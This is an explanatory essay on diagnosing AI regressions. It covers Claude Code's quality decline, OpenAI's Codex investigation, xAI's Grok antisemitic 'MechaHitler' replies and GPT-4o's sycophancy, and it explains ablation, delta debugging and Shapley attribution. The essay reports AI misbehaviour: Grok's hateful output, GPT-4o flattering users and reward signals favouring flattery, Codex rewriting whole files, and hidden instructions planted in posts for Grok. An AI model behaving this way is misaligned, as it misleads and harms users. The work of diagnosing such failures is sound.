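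The possible combinations of model and prompt make the problem clearer:

| | Without the length limit | With the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Before April 16 | April 16–20, for users who kept the old model |
| Opus 4.7 | After April 20 | April 16–20, for users who switched |

A user who switched on April 16 went from the top left cell to the bottom right, so the model and the prompt changed together. Anthropic instead compared the two cells in each row. It removed individual lines from the prompt (an ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. In one of these evaluations, the length limit lowered the score by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The new model therefore can't explain the drop, and there is no sign that the length limit was harmful only in combination with that model.

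The line may still have interacted with the rest of the prompt. Anthropic writes that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". An ablation that removes one line measures that line's effect with the rest of the prompt in place, so the same line might do less damage in a different prompt.

Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it did or whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. With many lines tested on many evaluations, a few drops of this size could appear by chance. A similar drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had repeated the test on new tasks.

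Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no regression. The evaluations may have lacked the right tasks or been too small. If a model solves 60% of tasks and a new line reduces this to 57%, detecting the drop takes about 4,200 runs of each version, according to the earlier formula for comparing two rates. Outsiders had even less chance of noticing. The testing service MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day, and *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that one day's result has to move by about 13.8 points to be significant. With 1,400 tasks the threshold falls to 2.3 points, but running that many takes 28 days, and the length limit was active for about four.

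### Doubts about the account

Many users did not believe that the three changes were the whole story. Fortune (2026) covered the backlash on April 14, in the middle of the supposedly good interval, along with a claim by OpenAI's revenue chief that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. Some users suspected that Anthropic had made the product worse to save computation. Anthropic told the magazine that the issues had "specific technical causes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*), and in its postmortem it denied ever degrading its models on purpose. Anthropic also acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

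Saving computation may well have been part of the motive. Medium effort uses fewer tokens, and the March 26 change was meant to reduce the computation needed to resume a session. But that motive would explain why Anthropic made those changes, which would still have caused the problems. A more serious doubt is whether there was a fourth cause.

One candidate is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default on February 9. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) looked into five bad sessions that a user had sent in. All their requests had used high effort, so the new default effort level was not the cause. The model had not reasoned at all in the steps where it invented facts, such as the version of a payment company's API, while the steps with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and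 suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon reported more bad sessions.

A few sessions from one user can't rule out adaptive thinking as a cause, since some of the new failures might have happened anyway. The caching bug was still active then, but it doesn't obviously explain the missing reasoning, because it deleted old reasoning but didn't stop the model from producing more. The postmortem doesn't discuss adaptive thinking.

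The largest outside analysis also points to something earlier. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip company AMD, examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Claw Times, the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected the model stopping too early or avoiding responsibility never went off before March 8, then went off about ten times a day until the end of the month. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. The timing of the script's alarms fits the effort change to within a few days.

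However, Laurenzo estimated that reasoning depth had already fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun to hide reasoning from users and that the hidden text was missing from the saved transcripts, which probably distorted the analysis. That is a reasonable objection to the 67% estimate, but it can't explain why the model read less code before editing. Adaptive thinking could also have reduced reasoning in February, so the available evidence doesn't rule out a fourth cause.

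Other measurements are less informative. Nolan reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes its team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but nobody can match this drop to a change without the dates, settings and tasks. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those figures compare different models and are nearly the same, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March.

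Some users also doubted that the fix was complete. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after April 20. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, which said only that it had removed the length limit. The user wrote a script to counteract five unwanted behaviors and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted all five behaviors at once, so the results don't show which correction mattered.

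### What customers could see

A customer searching the public record could have found only one of the three changes. Anthropic's changelog lists dozens of small fixes for March 26, April 10 and April 16, including one for a missing background colour behind certain emoji, but it doesn't mention the deletion of reasoning, its repair or the length limit. For users, the deletion and the length limit were both extrinsic causes.

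Anthropic promised to have more of its employees use the public version, to test every prompt change on each model separately, and to release any change that might reduce quality gradually. It also promised to apply changes meant for one model only to that model, which would have kept the length limit from affecting Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Since July 17, Claude Code's transcripts have included the effort level for each model message, according to Anthropic's later changelog (2026). With that information, the user who sent Cherny five bad sessions could have ruled out the new default without asking Anthropic. A later release added the prompt, tool definitions and model parameters to the sessions that users agree to share after a feedback survey.

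## An investigation of Codex that found no main cause, autumn 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on September 15, 2025. Around that time, more users began to complain in public that Codex was performing worse. OpenAI saw no problem in its own use of the product or in its main metrics, but it announced an investigation on October 24. A week later it published the results in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, which reported no single large fault. The team blamed a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. Ten weeks later, an outside developer reported a fault that the investigation had missed.

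### Removing variables

OpenAI had no failing test to bisect with, so the team listed possible causes and checked each one. This method finds a cause only if it is on the list and the check can detect it.

The team began by simplifying the system. Codex had many feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users without a new release. Sixty such switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two users with the same version could be running quite different software. OpenAI removed over 60 flags and was still removing another 80 when it published the report. It also moved all its employees to the setup that the public used.

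Removing flags makes later comparisons easier, but it also changes the system under investigation. If one of the 60 flags caused some of the complaints, removing it may have fixed the problem without anyone learning which flag it was.

The team also collected better evidence from users. A new version of the `/feedback` command let people label a conversation as good or bad and describe the problem. Engineers could then trace that conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. With enough reports, a faulty group of machines should stand out, for example if it handled 5% of requests but accounted for 20% of the bad reports. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A separate group worked full-time on coming up with hypotheses and testing them one by one, until it had either rejected each one or fixed the fault.

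### What OpenAI found

Some of the older hardware was slightly worse. The team ran the same evaluations on each type of machine and trained statistical models to look for links between hourly user retention and features such as software version, time of day, subscription plan and hardware. Retention is weak evidence by itself, since people also stop when they have finished their work, but it gave some support to the evaluations. OpenAI withdrew the hardware. Tibo doesn't give the size of the effect or the share of requests these machines handled.

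Long conversations were a second problem. When a conversation has almost filled the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, Codex has the model summarise it, and the harness replaces the conversation with the summary. This is called compaction. The model loses any detail the summary leaves out, and after two compactions it may be working from a summary of a summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that results got worse as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team changed the harness to avoid repeated summaries and added a warning advising users to keep conversations short.

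The clearest fault was in constrained sampling, in which the serving software blocks tokens that would break a required format. A bug there produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. One answer about a user's code changed from English to Korean. Such a distinctive symptom makes the link to the bug convincing, but OpenAI estimated that the bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

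User reports also revealed that when the editing tool rejected a change, the model sometimes deleted and rewrote the whole file, which could do damage if interrupted. In a few other sessions, it kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. Users had complained that Codex was slow, although OpenAI had measured an improvement in response times. Tibo attributes the retries to the model, which OpenAI had designed to be very persistent.

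### What OpenAI ruled out

The exclusions rested on several kinds of evidence:

| Suspect | Evidence for ruling it out |
|---|---|
| Command-line versions from 0.40 onwards | Evaluations of every version on the live servers |
| Two months of prompt changes | Evaluations |
| Web search | Evaluations of its effect when switched on |
| Changes to the Responses API, which passes requests to the model | A second review of over 100 code changes, and a comparison of the tokens sent to the model by versions from several months |
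| Two extra newline characters found in that comparison | "Additional analysis", with no method given |
| Errors in setting the working directory | No change in how common they were |

Comparing tokens is a strong method because the result doesn't depend on chance. If two versions of the API send identical tokens, the way they build the input can't explain any difference in the answers. The only difference found was the two newlines around the description of the model's tools. They may well have changed individual answers, as any change to the input can, without affecting the failure rate.

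Tibo gives no scores or numbers of runs, so outsiders can't tell how large a decline the evaluations could have missed. They did detect an expected improvement in version 0.45, which performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. But a change of that size in token use is usually much easier to detect than a loss of one or two points in the success rate.

The evaluations also ran every command-line version on the current servers with the current model, so a decline in the model itself would have affected all versions equally and not shown up in the comparison. Such a decline was possible because OpenAI had told developers, in a September 23 update to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), that it would regularly update the model snapshot behind GPT-5-Codex. The October report doesn't mention a test for changed weights, which would have run the September and October snapshots on the same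 tasks and servers.

### A decline without a culprit

Performance can fall even when nobody has changed the system. Suppose again that the online shop's assistant makes forbidden refund promises in 20% of disputes over returns and nowhere else. In November, 10% of all conversations are disputes, so the overall rate is 2%. In January, when people send back unwanted Christmas presents, disputes rise to 30% of conversations and the overall rate rises to 6%. A bad update could cause the same increase.

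A short calculation separates the two explanations. Let *w*ₖ be the share of conversations of kind *k* and *r*ₖ the failure rate within that kind, with a prime for the later period. The change in the overall rate *R* is then

$$R'-R=\sum_k (w'_k-w_k)\,r_k+\sum_k w'_k\,(r'_k-r_k)$$

The first sum comes from the change in use, and the second comes from changes in how often the assistant fails at the same kind of conversation. For the shop, the first is four percentage points and the second is zero. However, the split can be wrong if the conversations within a category change. If the January disputes are harder than the November ones, for example, the second sum will be above zero even though the assistant hasn't changed.

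A fixed set of test conversations keeps the shares constant, so the shop would find the same failure rate in both months and could stop looking for a change to blame. With live conversations, it might wrongly blame a commit it made in December.

Tibo describes several shifts of this kind. More people were using Codex, and using it more often, which would produce more complaints even at a constant failure rate. Users had also connected more outside tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups. A growing share of sessions went through compaction, even though the numbers of turns and tokens per session had been fairly steady for several weeks. The report doesn't explain why compaction became more common.

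OpenAI's evidence shows that these shifts lowered performance, but not by how much. Measuring the effect would require the share of sessions with each number of compactions, before and after, and the failure rate for each number. OpenAI published neither. The timing is also hard to explain, because a gradual change in habits doesn't naturally produce a wave of complaints around a launch date unless the launch itself brought new users and harder tasks.

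According to Tibo, new OpenAI features such as compaction encouraged some of these shifts. The commit that added compaction may therefore have contributed to the decline by making very long conversations practical, but a fixed set of short tasks would give the same results before and after that commit.

### The change that the investigation missed

Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a fault in how Codex ran other programs. Codex starts a user's scripts and tests as subprocesses, which normally inherit the user's environment variables, named values that programs read as settings. One of these, `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` on Linux or `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH` on macOS, lists folders to search for shared libraries. From version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025, Codex deleted these variables as it started. On an affected machine, the result might look like this:

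```
In the user's own terminal
    LD_LIBRARY_PATH = /opt/mkl/lib     Python finds the fast maths library
In a command that Codex runs
    LD_LIBRARY_PATH is empty           Python falls back to a slow one
```

Often there was no error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation with a fast maths library took about 0.24 seconds when the variable was present and 2.71 seconds when it was missing, or 11.3 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that fell back from a graphics chip to the main processor, but doesn't give the timings.

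Fitch attributes the problem to pull request 4521, merged on September 30, which made "process hardening" automatic in released versions to protect Codex from tampering. In the message attached to its fix, OpenAI said it had added the hardening as a precaution rather than in response to a known security problem.

Bolin (2025) had added the code slightly earlier, as an optional secure mode, in *feat*, a commit of September 25. The commit message describes blocking debuggers and preventing the system from saving Codex's memory after a crash. It doesn't mention deleting variables, so someone searching the messages for possible causes could easily have missed it. A comment in the code notes that official Linux releases ignored variables of this type anyway, and that the program deleted them "just to be sure". On Linux, the deletion apparently did nothing for Codex itself and affected only the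 programs it started.

Fitch opened issue 8945 on January 8, 2026, and the next day OpenAI merged pull request 8951, which removed the hardening from the command-line program. In the message accompanying the fix, OpenAI also cited issue 8472 and acknowledged that missing variables can cause significant performance problems. Only the later of the two September commits changed what ordinary users experienced, but SZZ would probably trace the fix to both, because the lines the fix removed appear to come partly from each.

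### Why the checks passed

OpenAI's evaluations ran from version 0.40, three releases before the fault, to the newest version, but showed no regression. Fitch points out that the deletion happened before the main program, its logging or any profiler had started, so the diagnostics couldn't record it. This may explain why the logs showed nothing. The evaluations could still have detected the slowdown without a logged cause, but only if they ran on machines that relied on the deleted variables, included a task that used the affected libraries, and either measured time or had a strict time limit. Tibo doesn't describe the test machines.

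The other methods had gaps in the same place. The feedback tool let engineers follow a conversation through OpenAI's servers, whereas the slow command ran on the user's computer. The listed inputs to the retention models included the operating system and the Codex version, but nothing about installed libraries. Moving employees to the public setup would have helped only if their computers resembled the affected ones, and an engineer who tried a development build would have seen nothing at all, since those builds skipped the hardening. (Anthropic's employees later missed a Claude Code bug partly because an unrelated experiment hid it from them.)

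OpenAI had a reason to look at this code in December, when Bolin made another commit, *fix* (2025), to stop the same start-up routine from crashing on an environment variable it couldn't decode. The deletion stayed in place for another month.

### How much it could explain

The fault can't explain the first complaints, which began about two weeks before the change was merged. It also isn't obviously connected to answers that switched languages or lost details after compaction.

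Complaints about slowness fit much better. If a user's calculation took ten times as long, Codex might well time out and retry with a longer limit, as it did in sessions that OpenAI examined. The model's persistence may therefore only partly explain those retries. A timeout could also lead the model to abandon a correct approach, which would look to the user like worse judgement. Neither Tibo nor Fitch reports whether any of the sessions OpenAI examined came from an affected machine.

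The number of affected users was probably small. Fitch lists the affected setups as older installations of the package manager Conda, scientific computing clusters and custom libraries from vendors. Programs that store the location of their libraries in their files didn't need the variables. The fault could do even less harm on a Mac, because some programs there never receive `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH`. *Why does DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH keep disappearing!?* shows that, in an ordinary terminal, the variable doesn't reach Apple's own copy of Python but does reach a copy installed with the package manager Homebrew.

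A fault can still badly affect a small group of users. Suppose 1% of sessions depend on such a library, and the fault raises their failure rate from 40% to 90%. The failure rate across all sessions then rises only from 40% to 40.5%. Detecting that rise in a random sample would take about 150,000 runs of each version, whereas testing only the affected machines would take about ten runs of each.

Fitch presents the discovery as a defeat for a specialised team that had searched "for weeks". That is somewhat unfair, because the concentrated effort described in the October report lasted one week, and OpenAI then set up a permanent team to continue it. The report's main statement may also still be true, because OpenAI said only that it had not found a large issue behind a consistent decline. The report did not establish that Codex worked properly on every user's machine, and for some users it didn't.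 If OpenAI had listed the operating systems, libraries and tasks in its evaluations, those users could have seen that it had not tested a setup like theirs.

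## Finding the responsible lines of Grok's prompt, July 2025

For much of July 8, 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, later published the three lines it blamed, which came from old instructions that a code update had accidentally restored.

### What xAI reported

X users can tag @grok in a post to get a public reply. On July 8, some of these replies praised Hitler, and in some the bot called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published.

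xAI apologised and explained the incident late on July 11, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The page *Groks instructies* reproduces the full explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that ran before the model, and the new code began to append deprecated instructions to the bot's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. They switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., when the update had been live for 16 hours.

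The appended text contained 11 instructions, most of them mundane, such as a ban on links. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and named three "operative lines":

- The bot should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already said.

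According to xAI, these lines led the bot to prioritize being engaging over its core values and to go along with whatever earlier posts in a thread said, including hate speech. The company deleted the instructions, then simulated the threads that had triggered the worst replies to confirm the problem was gone.

That last check is weak if xAI reran each thread only once. The ablations are better evidence if xAI compared failure rates over many runs, but it published neither the rates nor the number of runs.

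### The code, the lines and the weights

The code update explains why the failures began that night. Bisecting xAI's code with a reliable test would find that update. SZZ might well miss it, because the fix deleted the old instructions, and SZZ would trace those lines to the change that first added them, perhaps months earlier and for a different version of the bot.

The three lines explain why the update produced hateful replies instead of, say, replies without links. If xAI is right, appending only the other eight instructions would have done little harm.

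Neither of these explains why the model responded as it did. None of the 11 instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and a person told to be engaging and match the tone of a conversation wouldn't normally take that as permission to praise Hitler. That part of the explanation is in the model's weights. Reverting the update or rewording the lines can stop the failures without reducing the model's underlying tendency to produce them.

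Users contributed too. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, shows the bot early in the day praising Hitler when baited, then condemning him in a follow-up. Screenshots of the worst replies spread, and more people joined in to see what they could get it to say. As with Codex, a change in how people used the system may have added to the failures. *No Grok No*, an essay from that week by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that posts can carry invisible instructions to Grok, so a screenshot doesn't show everything the bot received.

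### Delta debugging on an eight-line prompt

xAI doesn't describe how it chose which lines to remove. Software engineers have a standard method for this, delta debugging, which shrinks a failing input, or a set of changes, to a smaller one that still fails. The classic algorithm is ddmin, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, set out in three steps:

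1. Split the lines into two halves and test each half by itself. If one still causes the failure, keep only that half and start again.
2. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and test what is left. If the failure still occurs, discard the removed part for good.
3. When no part can go, make the parts half as large and repeat. Stop when removing any single line makes the failure disappear.

Suppose the online shop's assistant promises forbidden refunds with this prompt:

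```
1  You answer questions from customers of a bicycle shop.
2  Keep answers under 80 words.
3  If a customer is unhappy, offer whatever puts it right.
4  Give prices in euros.
5  Use the customer's first name.
6  Settle every complaint yourself. Never pass one to staff.
7  Don't discuss other shops.
8  Reply in the customer's language.
```

Lines 3 and 6 cause the failure together. With line 3 but not line 6, the assistant offers to ask the staff for an exception. With line 6 but not line 3, it settles the complaint by explaining the return policy. If the test is perfectly reliable, the search goes like this:

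| Lines in the prompt | Refund promise? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No, no | Neither half is enough |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, then 7–8 | No to all four | No pair is enough |
| 3–8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 3–6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, then 6, each alone | No to all four | No single line is enough |
| 4, 5, 6 | No | Keep 3 |
| 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
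| 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 |

The search takes 16 different tests. Here the shop could have found the same two lines in eight tests by deleting one line at a time from the full prompt, as Anthropic did with individual lines of Claude Code's prompt. But this simpler ablation misses both lines when each would cause the failure alone, because the failure persists when only one is deleted. Delta debugging finds one of them, and the shop can find the other by removing the first and searching again.

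Deleting a line shows whether it is necessary for the behavior, given the rest of the prompt, and testing it alone shows whether it is sufficient. Lines 3 and 6 are each necessary, and they are sufficient only together. These results hold only for the model the shop tested.

xAI's three lines could be related in either way. If the bot needed all three to go wrong, deleting any one of them would have stopped the hateful replies. If each line raised the failure rate separately, deleting one would have removed only part of the problem. Testing all eight combinations of the three lines would distinguish these cases, whereas the full set of 11 instructions has 2,048 combinations. xAI published no such comparison, so "operative" could mean either.

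### Delta debugging when failures are random

Suppose instead that the assistant promises a refund in 20% of runs when both lines are present and in 2% otherwise. If the shop runs each version of the prompt once, it has about a 0.1% chance of getting all 16 results right.

If a version with both responsible lines passes by chance, ddmin may keep a harmless line, leaving the shop with more lines to investigate. If a version missing one of the responsible lines fails by chance, ddmin discards the missing line and never reconsiders it. For example, if the first test, on lines 1–4, fails by chance, ddmin discards line 6. This kind of error is possible in 12 of the 16 tests, and the chance of at least one is about 22%.

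The shop can get more reliable results by running each version repeatedly. If it runs each one 50 times, or 800 runs in all, and counts a version as failing when at least five runs fail, it gets all 16 results right about 89% of the time. With the usual rates of 2% and 6%, even 375 runs per version, or 6,000 in all, would give the right answer on all four versions that contain both lines only about 41% of the time.

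Probabilistic variants of delta debugging exist, but they address a different uncertainty. ProbDD gives each line a probability *p* of being needed for the failure, such as the 0.2 that *WDD* (2024) uses as an example. It then tries to delete the *s* lines with the lowest probabilities, choosing *s* to make the expected number of deleted lines as large as possible:

$$E(s)=s\prod_{i=1}^{s}(1-p_i)$$

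For the eight-line prompt, deleting either four or five lines gives the highest expected gain, 1.64 lines. If ProbDD deletes four and the failure disappears, at least one of them was needed to cause it. ProbDD then restores all four and divides each one's probability by 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), which raises it from 0.2 to 0.34. The next attempt starts with lines whose probability is still low.

ProbDD needs fewer tests and less time than ddmin, but Zhang and colleagues found that its probabilities contribute little to the improvement. A simplified version that replaced the probabilities with a counter performed just as well on 76 benchmarks. Most of the gain came from skipping tests that rarely succeed, such as ddmin's repeated attempts to remove the same group. Unlike ddmin, ProbDD doesn't guarantee that every remaining line is needed.

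ProbDD still takes each test result as certain, so one chance failure can make it permanently discard a responsible line. A version for prompts would need to treat results as Git bayesect does, so that a single run only shifts the probabilities.

### Was the cause independent of the model?

xAI described the root cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". In a narrow sense this means that nobody had changed the weights that night. The company also reported that no other service using its models had been affected, and *No Grok No* notes that, by all accounts so far, Grok behaved normally in its private chat tab. If the tab and the bot used the same weights, the weights alone were not enough to cause the failure.

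But several observers suspected that the bot's model had changed a few days earlier. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which xAI was about to announce. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, reports that Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspected the same. Walls's evidence, which is suggestive at best, was that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion. If Walls and Ringer were right, though, the old instructions might have been fairly harmless with the previous model.

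xAI's claim is much harder to believe if it is read more broadly to mean that the weights made no difference. *No Grok No* says with great confidence that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have behaved this way if given the line that people were blaming at the time. Solomon Messing of New York University, interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, also thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a prompt. Both comments came before xAI's explanation and concerned a different line, and neither included experimental results. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute took nearly the opposite view, telling PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". xAI's ablations support his view for Grok.

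Neither xAI nor these critics reported running the three lines on another company's model. The experiment would be simple, since it needs only the same threads, with and without the lines, on two models. Invented results might look like this:

| Share of hateful replies | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.1% | 10% |
| Another model | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With these figures, either deleting the lines or changing the model would prevent nearly all the failures. Blaming either would be correct, because the harm comes from their interaction. If the other model also failed in 10% of runs, xAI's claim would be well supported even in the broader sense.

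Musk's comments are consistent with the model's weights having contributed to the hateful replies. On July 9 he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a general tendency of the bot. According to 80,000 Hours, Musk announced after Grok came back that xAI was giving up on fixing the problem with a better prompt, because several hours of trying had made Grok too left-wing. This doesn't show that the hateful replies continued without the three lines, since Musk wanted a particular political slant as well as an end to those replies.

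xAI's account also leaves out other changes to the prompt. A few days earlier the company had added a line to the published prompt that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if it could substantiate them. It deleted this line after the incident. Walls, quoted in *No Grok No*, pointed to a larger edit two days before, which had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. xAI's ablations concerned the appended instructions, so they may have measured the effect of the three lines only in a prompt that already had these edits. The same essay quotes replies about Jewish influence in Hollywood that it treats as an earlier, milder stage of the trouble. It gives no times for them, but the appended lines can't explain any reply posted before 11 p.m. on July 7.

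### The edits of February and May

xAI had blamed prompt edits for two earlier incidents. In February 2025, Grok stopped using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found an instruction to do exactly this in the prompt, which they could read. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said that xAI had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

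On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The company took more than a day to answer reporters, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and never released the modified wording.

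| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the prompt changed | Someone edited it | Someone edited it | Code appended old instructions |
| Could users read the new wording at the time? | Yes | No | No |
| Did xAI release it later? | It was already visible | No | Yes |
| Link between wording and behaviour | Obvious | Obvious, if xAI's description is accurate | Unclear without experiments |

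In February, reading the prompt was enough to find the cause. In May it probably would have been enough too, if anyone outside xAI had been able to see the edit. The July incident was the first that needed ablation, because the lines look fairly harmless and their effect depends on the thread and the model.

### What a published prompt lets outsiders check

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. In July, the published prompts partly misled people about which lines were responsible. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users blaming new instructions in the published prompt that told Grok to assume the media are biased, and others soon blamed the "politically incorrect" line. The lines that xAI eventually named were not in the published file, because the code added them when the bot ran. A company that wants outsiders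 to check its explanation has to publish the full text that reaches the model, or at least the code that assembles it.

A public prompt history is still useful because it lets readers see when a company changed its instructions. After the May incident, DiResta called for visible, versioned prompts in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. When Grok 4 began giving its surname as Hitler, Willison (2025) could follow xAI's next repair through a public commit that added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity. The repair also suggests that the July 7 update's effects outlasted it, because Grok's searches could now find posts and articles about "MechaHitler".

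Outsiders can also test whether a live system still behaves as it did under a known prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a model the same few questions many times before and after a possible change. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The test averages these lists for each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. Like model equality testing, it shuffles the answers to allow for chance.

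They tried this on three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using pairs of short prompts in which one prompt had a religious or political bias. One biased prompt, for example, added a sentence to the neutral one making the assistant a believing Christian. The test detected 407 of 417 altered prompts and raised five false alarms in 183 comparisons where nothing had changed. With Grok 4's much longer published prompt, it detected a conservative Christian version in all 37 trials and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons without a change. All 37 trials used the same altered prompt, so the result covers only one edit. They couldn't try the May edit because xAI had not released it.

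A test like this might have flagged the July change within hours, though it is sensitive enough to react to a spelling mistake in a prompt. Finding the three responsible lines would still have required ablation. For a bot on X, ablation requires saved copies of the threads and search results, because people delete posts and xAI removed many of Grok's.

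## Tracing ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins to training

xAI could test the lines it suspected by deleting them from a prompt and running the bot again. Leaving out a change to training is much harder, because someone has to train the model again, and usually only the developer can. OpenAI has published accounts of two searches for a cause of this kind. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a year later the company explained why its models had started talking about goblins.

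### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when that made its answers less honest. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

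A few days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a fuller account. The update had included several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI judged that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

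In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward could encourage sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

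Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to reinforce flattery.

The rollback is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it can't show which part of the update was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that trained the model with one part left out. It also changed the prompt before restoring the old weights, so any improvement users noticed early in the week could have come from either change.

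OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Such trials use measures like the share of thumbs-up ratings, so they were likely to favour a model that had just learned to get them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

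### Dividing ten points between two changes

An invented example shows why blame is hard to divide when changes interact. Changes A and B both go into an update, and the developer measures how often each possible version flatters the user:

| Changes included | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A only | 3% |
| B only | 3% |
| A and B | 12% |

The update raises the rate by 10 points, from 2% to 12%. If the developer removes change A from the full update, the rate falls to 3%, so A seems to account for 9 points. Removing change B gives the same result, so the two estimates add up to 18 points, 8 more than the total increase. If the developer instead adds each change alone to the old model, each raises the rate by 1 point, which leaves 8 of the 10 points unexplained.

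Those 8 points are the interaction (12 − 3 − 3 + 2). Removing one change at a time counts them twice, and adding one at a time doesn't count them at all.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging over every order in which the developer could add the changes. If A goes in first, it adds 1 point. If it goes in second, it adds 9. The average is 5, and B also gets 5, so the total is correct. For a set *N* of *n* changes, the value for change *i* is

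$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the failure rate of a version that includes only the changes in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *i*.

The Shapley value divides a total fairly, but the developer can't tell from it what to fix. Suppose the rate had risen to 12% with A alone, with B alone, and with both together. Each change would again get 5 points, but removing only one would not lower the rate, whereas in the original example it removes nine-tenths of the rise. This difference isn't visible from the Shapley values alone, so it is better to publish all four rates.

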